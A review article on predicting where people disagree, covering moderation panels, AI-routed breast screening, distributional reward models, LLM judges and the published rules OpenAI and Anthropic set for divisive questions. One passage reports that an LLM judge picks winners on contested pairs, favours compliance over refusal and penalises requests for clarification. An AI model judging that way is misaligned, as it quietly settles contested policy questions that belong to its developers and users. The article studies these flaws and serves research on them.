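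This time, panels had to review about 60% of comments before decisions were nearly as consistent as they would be if panels reviewed every comment. The model had far fewer comments to learn from, only one label for each, and a different task. Koshy and colleagues did not separate the effects of these differences, so it is unclear whether a community with a longer log would do better.

The workers also predicted whether at least five of six other people would agree about each test comment, and earned 10 cents for every correct answer. The workers and the model were each right 62% of the time. Someone who always predicted agreement would have done about as well, at about 61%, because the reported precision and recall imply that people split on about 39% of the comments. The model ranked the comments somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.63. On the larger toxicity dataset, its AUROC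 was 0.69.

### How moderators used the forecast

Six moderators, five of whom had taken part in the first interviews, then tried Venire in a test queue that had no effect on Reddit. They played new members of the r/ChangeMyView team and judged real comments for about 20 minutes while thinking aloud. The model was trained on 3,369 of the community's actual moderation decisions. It recommended a panel when it predicted that less than 70% of the team would agree, and warned moderators when it predicted that at least 80% of the team would disagree with their decision.

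All six started panels when they were unsure. Five considered a panel when the forecast differed from their own decision, but only two considered one because the forecast showed a split team. Most of them therefore used something like the rule that did better in the simulations, without knowing those results. Four also took a matching forecast as a reason not to start a panel.

Three moderators reported that the forecasts didn't change their view of whether a comment should be removed. But one said that when the model was certain and they were not, "I would probably just go with what the model predicts". Koshy and colleagues think moderators generally kept their own judgment, but acknowledge that people may not notice such influence on themselves.

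They worry that every moderator might follow the forecast without telling the others their own view. The votes would then no longer be independent. If developers retrained the model on those decisions, it might predict less and less disagreement even though the moderators' views had not changed.

A simple precaution is to show the forecast only after a moderator has voted. The predicted-majority rule would work just as well, because it compares the forecast with that vote. But new moderators would lose some guidance, and four of the six participants found the forecasts useful for learning the community's norms.

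The think-aloud study shows how moderators might use Venire, but the evidence that it improves consistency comes only from the simulations. In a live community, moderators would choose which comments to handle, and the model would have few examples of how they judge any comments they avoid.

### When reviewers decide what to flag

A platform could instead ask reviewers to flag whatever they find too difficult. In *QuanReview*, Musacchio, Giner Pulero and colleagues (2026) tried this on a different task, in which reviewers compared human and model annotations of quantities in humanitarian reports. They could accept either version, combine the two, or flag a pair they could not resolve.

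Five reviewers worked on the same ten documents, which contained 78 conflicting pairs. They agreed on which pairs to flag no more than chance would predict (Fleiss' kappa of −0.01), but they agreed fairly well on how to resolve them (kappa of 0.62). A rule that escalated every pair flagged by at least one reviewer would have escalated 65 of the 78 pairs (83%).

In the full project, eight reviewers flagged between 2.0% and 24.5% of their pairs, although some of this variation may be because they reviewed different documents. Ten shared documents are a small sample, and annotating quantities is different from judging insults, but the result suggests that a flag mainly reflects one person's uncertainty. If a platform used single flags as training labels for contested items, its model could learn to predict who reviewed each item.

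### One reader or two in breast screening

The strongest evidence that a model can choose how many people should examine a case comes from medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

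In the other, a model gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The model also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The results were:

| | Model chose one or two readers | Always two readers |
|---|---|---|
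| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's standard for being no worse than two readers. According to ecancer, interim results had already shown that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

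This is strong evidence for letting a model choose between one and two readers, but the model routed mammograms by predicted cancer risk, not by predicted disagreement between radiologists. Raghu and colleagues predicted disagreement between doctors on retinal photographs but did not use the predictions to route patients. The Swedish trial also tested the routing and the marks together, so the marks may account for some or most of the improvement in detection.

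The result is even harder to apply to moderation because no later test can settle whether an insult was acceptable, whereas a later diagnosis can reveal a cancer that a radiologist missed.

Another screening trial, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the two radiologists from deferring to the model by hiding its results from them and using it as an independent third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this worked better than conventional reading. But both radiologists still read every case, so this approach lacked the savings of using a single reader.

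### What sends a post to a person today

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses one model to predict whether a post breaks a rule and a separate system to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a review team (Meta, 2022). Reviewers can make the final decision when a new model has low confidence. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a similar system, which may remove near-certain violations automatically and prioritizes less certain cases for human review.

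Meta ranks posts waiting for review by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. It also uses automation to send posts to reviewers with suitable language skills and subject knowledge, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*.

These factors are closer to decision risk than to disagreement. A fast-spreading threat is urgent even if every reviewer would remove it, while an insult that splits reviewers evenly can wait if hardly anyone sees it. The three factors concern the harm from leaving a post up. Meta has a separate system to reduce wrongful removals of high-impact content, described in *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*.

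Meta announced in January 2025 that it would more often require several reviewers to reach a decision before removing a post, and would sometimes ask a language model for a second opinion (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

None of these descriptions mentions predicted disagreement as a reason for human review. The closest is Meta's, which says that human reviewers get posts with unclear sentiment, complex language or images that depend on context. Reviewers may often disagree about such posts, but Meta does not describe predicting their votes. Its public explanations are brief and may omit such predictions, and they do not show what other platforms do.

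### Fewer reviewers and harder cases

In 2025, language models took over about half of the moderation requests that Meta used to give to people, and the company planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would lay off moderators in favor of AI systems, according to Bernard (2025) in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*.

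*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays Meta's report that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. It also cites employees who told the Guardian that the systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that some teams have only half or two thirds of their former staff.

Both can be true, because an average over all posts is a poor guide to the contested ones. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, the company compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying it. If the 13% figure was measured against the same standard, some of the mistakes counted may be differences of opinion.

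Automation has mixed effects on reviewers. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues write as co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. They say automation could spare reviewers some of the most harmful content. But if software handles the easy cases, each remaining case is likely to take more thought, so a shorter queue doesn't necessarily mean less work.

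Panels add votes to moderators' workload, and three of the moderators Koshy and colleagues interviewed worried about unnecessary recommendations. One compared moderation to factory work and wanted to finish the queue with as little harm to themselves as possible. Koshy and colleagues suggest that panels could also save work, because unsure moderators could vote on a case instead of leaving it for someone else. Their 20-minute sessions were too short to measure the effect on workload or stress.

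### Human review of complaints

In the European Union, a user's complaint can trigger human involvement regardless of how contested the post is. The Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms challenge restrictions on their posts and accounts, as well as decisions to reject their reports of illegal content. Article 20(6), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires qualified staff to oversee a platform's decisions on these complaints, so the platform can't leave them entirely to software.

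This duty applies to the complaint, so a platform can still make the original decision automatically. The wording also does not specify how closely a person must examine each case. In January 2026, a member of the European Parliament asked the European Commission how it enforces the rule (Arimont, 2026, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*).

Meta states that people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users whose accounts Meta had wrongly disabled could often appeal only to more AI. The two claims conflict unless many appeals end before they reach a person.

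Over two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also turn to independent dispute bodies, which overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025.

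Outside reviewers don't always get to see the disputed content, though. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, made more than 10,000 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026 but could review the content in fewer than 3,000 of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It urges platforms to send the content.

The rate at which appeals reverse decisions does not measure how much reviewers disagree. The second decision may correct an obvious error or rely on context that the first reviewer or system lacked, and the people who appeal are not a random sample of users. But an appeal can give a platform a second judgment on the same post, which moderation logs usually lack. If people made both decisions independently and with the same information, these pairs of decisions could help train a model to predict disagreement directly. The platform would also need second judgments on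 a random sample of posts that nobody appealed, because otherwise the training data would cover only the cases that users chose to contest.

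## Experiments on divisive answers in preference data

Developers train chatbots on people's choices between two answers, and sometimes pay several people to judge the same pair. Researchers have used these choices to test whether models can predict which answers will divide people.

### How a single reward hides a split

Annotators see a request with two answers, A and B, and choose the better one. From many such choices, a *reward model* learns to give each answer a number, its reward. Further training then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn high rewards. Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, where r is the reward:

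P(annotator chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose six of ten annotators choose answer A over answer B. A reward model trained on all ten choices fits them best with a reward difference of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Developers often keep only the majority's choice, which pushes the difference higher. Even when they keep every choice, a small difference can mean either that annotators find the answers about equally good or that two camps feel strongly in opposite directions.

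Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 point to everyone else. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but users choose the answer without it 80% of the time, so the reward model ranks that answer higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from such choices can always recover the order of the average values.

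### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual judgments behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of 10,000 pairs and could choose a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated both answers in each of 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. A one-point difference counted as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

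A pair counted as split if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was significant. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. A pair is called strongly split below if some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. This was true of 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a larger successor, also filters them out. Models trained on such releases therefore have few examples from which to learn what people disagree about.

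To find out why annotators split, Zhang and colleagues developed ten categories from 100 split pairs in each dataset. Three of them then classified 50 more from each, with a kappa of just under 0.6. A pair can have several causes:

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Different layouts for a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
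| Taste | Two recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Safety | Ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Chatbot's abilities | A garbled arithmetic question | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
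| Two kinds of refusal | A question that assumes Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A wrong algorithm for a mathematics problem | 14% | 24% |

Most of these splits don't need a human reviewer. A user who wants a shorter answer can ask for one, and a chatbot can ask what an unclear request means. Disagreements about refusals are more like the contested cases in moderation, but they were common only in MultiPref, which includes prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A system that escalated every split pair would therefore mostly send reviewers disagreements about length and layout.

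Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences, not from annotators' errors. But almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a reader can find a plausible reason even for a careless choice. Asking the same annotators again would test this conclusion better.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) takes the opposite view of the same two datasets, treating inconsistent choices as a sign of unreliable annotators. It estimates an average reliability of 0.646 for MultiPref and 0.617 for HelpSteer2. However, an annotator with unusual but stable tastes could also get a low score, so these estimates don't show whether the disagreement comes from unreliable annotators or from differences in taste.

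### From one reward to a distribution

A *distributional reward model* predicts a spread of rewards for each answer. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model predicts the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution. Its predicted probability that an annotator chooses A is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Another version predicts a probability for each of several fixed reward levels.

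They tested both on a dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The training data didn't show which standard applied to which pair. In the mean-and-variance version, the answers' text explained 89% of the variation in reward when the model was trained only on helpfulness choices, 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness choices, and 53% when it was trained on both. The lower percentage for the combined data thus revealed the conflict between the two standards.

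A system can also use the spread to be more cautious without involving a person. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked answers by the 1st percentile of their predicted distributions instead of the mean. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, this reduced how often the fixed-level model preferred the harmful answer from 32% to 13%, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. However, the disagreement here was between two sets of instructions, and people who follow the same instructions may disagree in ways that are harder to predict.

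A choice between two answers also says little about the spread. A six-to-four split fits a mean difference of 0.5 with a combined standard deviation of 2, but it fits 0.05 and 0.2 equally well. Zhang and colleagues therefore train their mean-and-variance model on ties and on the strength of preferences too:

1. The model predicts a mean and standard deviation for each answer.
2. The difference in reward has a mean of μ_A − μ_B and a variance of σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. The correlation ρ allows for annotators who judge similar answers alike. In training, it is the share of annotators who chose a tie, multiplied by a tuned factor.
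3. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The area under the normal curve in each range gives the probability of that label.
4. Training brings these probabilities closer to the shares of annotators who chose each label, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Take two invented pairs in which both answers have the same mean reward:

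| Label | Standard deviation of the difference: 0.5 | Standard deviation of the difference: 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 0.1% | 23% |
| A slightly better | 16% | 17% |
| Tie | 68% | 20% |
| B slightly better | 16% | 17% |
| B significantly better | 0.1% | 23% |

Most people are indifferent between A and B in the first pair but divided over them in the second. A single-valued reward model would give A and B equal rewards in both cases.

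To find split pairs, the system calculates |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), where λ is a tuned weight. Pairs with the lowest values are the most likely to be split, because their means (μ) are close and their spreads (σ) are wide.

For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a five-class model that predicts the share of annotators who would give an answer each rating from 1 to 5. Its disagreement score is the predicted share of 1s multiplied by the predicted share of 5s. The score reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the model predicts an even split between 1 and 5, but it is 0 when the model predicts a split between 2 and 4.

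### How well the models find splits

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 500 pairs from each dataset. For single-valued models, they treated a small difference in reward as a sign of disagreement. The AUROC for finding strongly split pairs was:

| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority choices | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all choices | 0.438 | 0.489 |
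| Nemotron, a large public reward model | 0.400 | – |
| Earlier mean-and-variance method | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance model | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Five-class model | – | 0.648 |

The single-valued models did slightly worse than guessing, probably because a small difference is more typical of answers that people agree are equally good. For a model trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings, the average difference was 0.86 on agreed ties, 1.34 on strongly split pairs and 1.57 on agreed preferences. Reversing Nemotron's ranking would give an AUROC of 0.600, close to the best result on MultiPref.

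The distributional models' results are modest. With an AUROC of 0.615, escalating the highest-scoring quarter of pairs would catch about 38% of the strongly split ones, compared with 25% under random selection, and only about 17% of the escalated pairs would be strongly split. These estimates assume that 11% of pairs are strongly split, as in MultiPref, and that the scores of split and other pairs follow normal curves of equal width. If the test sets had the usual share of strongly split pairs, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so the new mean-and-variance model's lead of 0.009 on HelpSteer2 could easily be chance.

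The new mean-and-variance model chose the preferred answer about as accurately as the Bradley–Terry models while also predicting variance. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model to output the disagreement score, so it is unclear whether predicting it directly would work better on preference data.

A normal distribution has only one peak, so it can't represent two groups of annotators who rate the same answer very differently. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model whose predicted distributions can have several peaks. On HelpSteer2, its predictions had multiple peaks more often for answers that annotators disagreed about more.

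*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also loses some of the information in the votes before training begins. It counts a tie as half a vote for each answer, so two votes for A and two ties give A a share of 0.75, the same as three votes for A and one for B, although only the second pair has an annotator who preferred B. It also discards pairs that come out exactly even, including every pair that splits four annotators two to two.

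### Judges that pick a winner anyway

Developers often replace human annotators with a language-model judge, which reads both answers and picks a winner or declares a tie. Zhang and colleagues measured how often one such judge picked a winner:

| Human judgments | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| All split pairs | 73.8% | 57.3% |
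| Strongly split pairs | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge picked a winner at least as often on pairs where annotators strongly disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. Across all pairs that split annotators in HelpSteer2, it declared ties somewhat more often than on agreed pairs, so its ties are a weak sign of disagreement.

When annotators split over whether to comply with a request, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Among refusals, it favored those that suggested a solution over those that only said they couldn't help. A chatbot developer who relies on this judge would therefore unknowingly decide a contested policy question.

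Zhang and colleagues used their five-class model to find divisive requests in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They scored how divisive the answers from five leading chatbots were, averaged the scores for each request and read the 50 most divisive requests. In 21, the chatbots differed over whether to comply, and the benchmark's judge always preferred compliance. Another eight requests were unclear. A chatbot asked for clarification in six of these, and the judge preferred a different answer in five of the six.

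They recommend removing divisive requests from general benchmarks. The method seems useful for finding candidates, but they didn't compare the 50 requests with a random sample, so we don't know how much better it is than chance. Removing the requests would also leave the benchmark without a test of how chatbots handle contested cases. Sending them to a panel instead would preserve that test.

### Judges that abstain

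A judge can instead abstain when its confidence is low. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) arranges judges from cheapest to most expensive, and each passes a pair to the next unless its confidence is above a threshold. The paper escalates to stronger models, but the pairs that remain after the last judge could go to people.

To estimate confidence, they prompt a judge five times with examples of different annotators' choices and average its predictions. On one of two datasets, this raised the AUROC for detecting GPT-4's errors from 0.642 to 0.723. Using examples with random labels raised it to 0.705, so most of that gain came from varying the prompt. On the other dataset, random labels gave almost no gain in AUROC.

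The thresholds come from a few hundred pairs that people have labeled. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it gradually, calculating an upper limit on the judge's true error rate each time. It stops when this limit exceeds the target. Suppose the target is 10% and a threshold accepts 200 pairs. With 10 errors, the upper limit at 90% confidence is about 7.6%, so the threshold passes. With 15 errors, it is about 10.5%, so the threshold fails, even though the observed error rate is 7.5%.

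On Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' choices between chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 78% of the time when it judged every pair. With a target of 85% agreement, the three judges together decided 63% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of these decisions.

The judges also tended to abstain where people disagreed. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new human judgments per pair. The average share of annotators who sided with the majority was 0.815 on pairs where the judges abstained and 0.902 on the rest. With so few annotators, even random choices would give an average of 0.69 to 0.75, so this difference is larger than it looks.

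Whether a judge abstains on contested pairs depends on the labels used to set its threshold. When annotators split six to four on a pair, a judge that always picks the majority's answer agrees with a single annotator only 60% of the time, so abstaining on such pairs helps it meet a high agreement target. If the threshold is set on majority labels, the same judge is always right, and abstaining doesn't help. A developer who wants people to review contested pairs should therefore calibrate the judge on individual annotators' choices.

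*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a simpler measure of confidence that also corrects for the order of the answers. If a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first but 30% when it comes second, the method averages these to 60% and treats the judge as unsure. With a 10% limit on errors, it accepted 43% to 58% of Chatbot Arena pairs, depending on the judge.

The method of Badshah and colleagues has a weaker guarantee than that of Jung and colleagues because it limits the error rate only on average over possible calibration sets. It would therefore accept the threshold with 15 errors in 200 pairs. Badshah and colleagues also exclude ties, so their guarantee doesn't cover pairs that people consider equally good.

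Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, combine several judges by majority vote. Different models' confidence scores use different scales, so a single threshold can effectively exclude a judge whose scores vary little. Cheng and colleagues therefore give each judge its own threshold, then adjust all the thresholds together. Of the tested methods that kept the guarantee, this one accepted the most pairs from different models on all three datasets.

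Their guarantee is easy to misread because it counts an abstention as correct. With a 10% limit on errors across all pairs, a panel that decides half of them could be wrong on 20% of its decisions.

All these guarantees also depend on whose choices count as correct. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined MultiPref pairs on which most experts disagreed with most crowdworkers. Three language-model judges agreed with the crowdworkers on 40% to 46% of these pairs and with the experts on 33% to 34%. A threshold calibrated on crowdworkers' choices might therefore miss its target when measured against experts' choices.

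### Choosing which pairs people should label

Developers also need to decide where human labels would most improve a reward model. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first have a language model label every pair and train a reward model on those labels. They then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports each label. They keep the labels it strongly supports and automatically reverse those where it strongly favors the other answer. People label pairs from the uncertain region ranked just before the reversed ones. The researchers then retrain the reward model, counting each human label four times, and repeat the process.

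The experiments used two datasets, one of chatbot conversations and one of summaries. On the conversations, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On the summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs helped much less.

These results are weak evidence about contested pairs, because Xu and colleagues removed much of the disagreement before the test. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, reversed the labels that contradicted its predictions (25% in one dataset and 20% in the other) and treated the resulting labels as correct. The "human" labels in the experiment were therefore partly a reward model's predictions, which another reward model could easily learn.

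They argue that most of the reversed labels had originally been wrong. As evidence, they report that a chatbot trained on the altered conversation labels beat a baseline 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the original labels. But a language model judged these comparisons, and such judges can favor one side when people genuinely disagree.

With unaltered labels, the same selection method might send people many pairs that the reward model can't learn because annotators disagree about them. The one human label on such a pair may reflect the minority's view, and the training process would then count it four times. Collecting a few labels for each selected pair would reveal some of these disagreements, but people would then label fewer pairs.

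## Published rules and tests for assistants on divisive questions

A moderator can leave a disputed comment for a colleague, but a chatbot usually has to reply within seconds and has no colleague to consult. If it predicts that a question will divide people, it can only use that prediction to shape its reply. It can decline, ask what the user means, set out the main views or answer plainly.

Asking helps when the question is unclear. Clear questions are harder, because people disagree about them for different reasons.

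### Three kinds of divisive question

Suppose that people split six to four on each of the following questions, so that all three have a disagreement score of 0.48. The votes are invented:

| Question | Why people disagree | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is euthanasia morally acceptable? | They hold different values | Set out the main views |
| Does social media cause depression in teenagers? | The evidence is unsettled | Explain what the evidence shows and where it conflicts |
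| Was 9/11 an inside job? | Some people reject settled evidence | Say no and explain why |

A system that has only the score must treat all three the same way. If it always presents two sides, it makes a disproved theory look like an open question, but if it always gives a direct answer, it takes a side on euthanasia and overstates what researchers know about social media.

The third example comes from real data. Wang, Zhu and Yang (2023), in *ControversialQA*, collected 9,952 questions from a Reddit forum, each with an answer that drew many votes both for and against. One answer claims that 9/11 was an inside job and another complains about gift cards as Christmas presents, so the votes alone don't distinguish a conspiracy theory from a matter of taste.

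Asking experts as well as the public would partly help, because experts would agree about 9/11 and split over social media. But ethicists also disagree about euthanasia, so disagreement among experts could reflect either a conflict of values or a lack of evidence. Someone still has to judge whether better evidence could settle the question.

Many questions mix the three kinds. In one test prompt from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, the user asserts that the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't making the borders safer. The number of people crossing the border is a factual matter, but whether to use soldiers to stop them is partly a question of values, so a good answer would treat the two differently.

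### Detecting controversial questions

*DELPHI* (Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find divisive questions on a large scale. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, scored 483,007 Quora questions for controversy from 1 to 5. The researchers then selected 29,201 of them, mostly those scored 4 or 5, for human annotation.

Five annotators rated how likely each question was to provoke strong emotions and how likely people were to hold opposing opinions on it. Questions that averaged at least 4 on both scales, such as "Does God exist?", counted as controversial. A question about which dogs are most cheerful also divides people, but hardly anyone gets upset about it. The emotion scale therefore separates matters of taste from more serious disputes, which a disagreement score can't do. Neither scale separates disputes over values from disputes over evidence.

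Only 2,281 questions (7.8%) met the standard. GPT-3.5's scores were a weak guide to which ones:

| GPT-3.5's score | Questions annotated | Share that annotators found controversial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,395 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 1,595 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 1,782 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 17,509 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 6,919 | 12.0% |

Even among questions with the highest score, annotators found seven in eight uncontroversial. Low scores were also unreliable, because so many questions received them. Weighting the controversial share at each score by the number of questions with that score suggests that about half of the controversial questions in the collection scored 3 or less. The same weighting gives an AUROC of about 0.75. These are rough estimates, since the sample contained only 84 controversial questions with low scores. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current ones may do better.

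The annotators' ratings were not very consistent either, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.35 on both scales. Sun and colleagues asked the annotators how the general public in the "Western world" would react to each question, rather than for their own opinions, so the ratings are themselves predictions of disagreement. All the annotators were native English speakers who had lived in Western Europe for long periods.

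A model's inconsistency may also be a sign that a question is divisive. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, gave several models about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, with rewordings and translations. The models answered less consistently on controversial topics, such as euthanasia, than on uncontroversial ones, such as Thanksgiving. This is an average difference, so inconsistency may still be a poor guide to any single question.

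### Early attempts at many-sided answers

Sun and colleagues also put the controversial questions to five language models and measured two things. They counted a model as acknowledging the controversy if its answer began with a phrase such as "As an AI language model". A language model then judged whether each answer was comprehensive, meaning that it covered diverse and opposing views:

| Model | Opened with the disclaimer | Comprehensive |
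|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | 99.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Falcon 40B | 42.2% | 58.9% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.9% | 33.3% |
| Dolly | 0% | 17.0% |

The disclaimer is a poor measure because a model can also use it to open a refusal. GPT-4 used it much less often than GPT-3.5 but gave more comprehensive answers. The paper names GPT-3.5 as the judge in one place and GPT-4 in another, but either way one of the tested models graded its own answers. Because every question was controversial, a model that gave two sides to everything would have scored perfectly.

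Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, tried to control what such an answer contains. They followed Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" principle, under which an article represents all the significant views that reliable sources have published. Their system works in three steps:

1. It takes one to three arguments for each side from ProCon, a website on which editors collect arguments about 72 debated topics.
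2. A language model turns them into a fluent answer with a short introduction.
3. A second model checks whether the answer adds an argument that the website did not supply or leaves out one that it did.

The check matters because the writing model made mistakes in 20% of its answers at the more random of two settings. The checking model detected added arguments with an AUROC of 0.953 and omitted ones with 0.905, compared with 0.840 and 0.795 for a method that compared the words in the answer with those in the arguments. The checking model was worse at detecting subtler errors, such as changing "consensus" to "unanimity" or dropping half an argument, with AUROCs of 0.851 and 0.756.

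Chang and colleagues took all their questions from ProCon's list, so they did not need to detect controversy. A fixed list is easy to inspect and correct, and editors can leave out questions that the evidence has settled. But it misses new disputes, and the system may fail to match an old one if a user words it differently.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) gives political debate as an example of a request that needs a default, since staying neutral can conflict with helping users explore ideas. OpenAI prefers defaults that users and developers can override.

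The company revised the document on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now follows five values meant to help models use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a case. Two of them apply directly to divisive questions. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes them, honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Honesty supports a plain answer about 9/11 and a qualified one about social media, while human agency supports leaving the verdict on euthanasia to the user.

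Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in practice. It contains a warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants or what future society should choose. Mowshowitz also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Divisive questions often lack obvious answers.

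Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic had already listed specific behaviors for political questions in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Claude should:

- avoid volunteering political opinions
- stay factually accurate on every topic
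- present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus"
- be able to describe each side's views in terms which that side would accept.

The third rule fits the distinction between kinds of question well. It calls for several perspectives on euthanasia, where there is no moral consensus, and on social media, where there is no empirical consensus, but not on 9/11, however many people believe the conspiracy theory. Anthropic includes the list in the standing instructions Claude receives before each conversation on Anthropic's website. It has also trained Claude to have related traits, such as avoiding strong partisan stances where "reasonable people can disagree".

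Anthropic doesn't explain how Claude should find out whether a consensus exists, and it doesn't describe a disagreement score. OpenAI's post on political bias, discussed below, doesn't describe one either. OpenAI chose its test topics from the platforms of the major US parties and from prominent cultural issues. In both cases, the model or its developers judge which questions are contested without measuring how much people disagree.

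Training can also work against such rules. Zhang and colleagues tested a language-model judge on preference data and found that it favored compliance over refusal and often gave lower scores to responses that asked for clarification.

### How the developers test even-handedness

Anthropic's test consists of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in a pair make the same request from opposing political positions, for example by asking for an essay in defense of each party's health care policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades the answers on three measures:

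- *Even-handedness*: whether both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported.
- *Opposing perspectives*: whether an answer includes caveats or counterarguments.
- *Refusals*: whether the model declines to help.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
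| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

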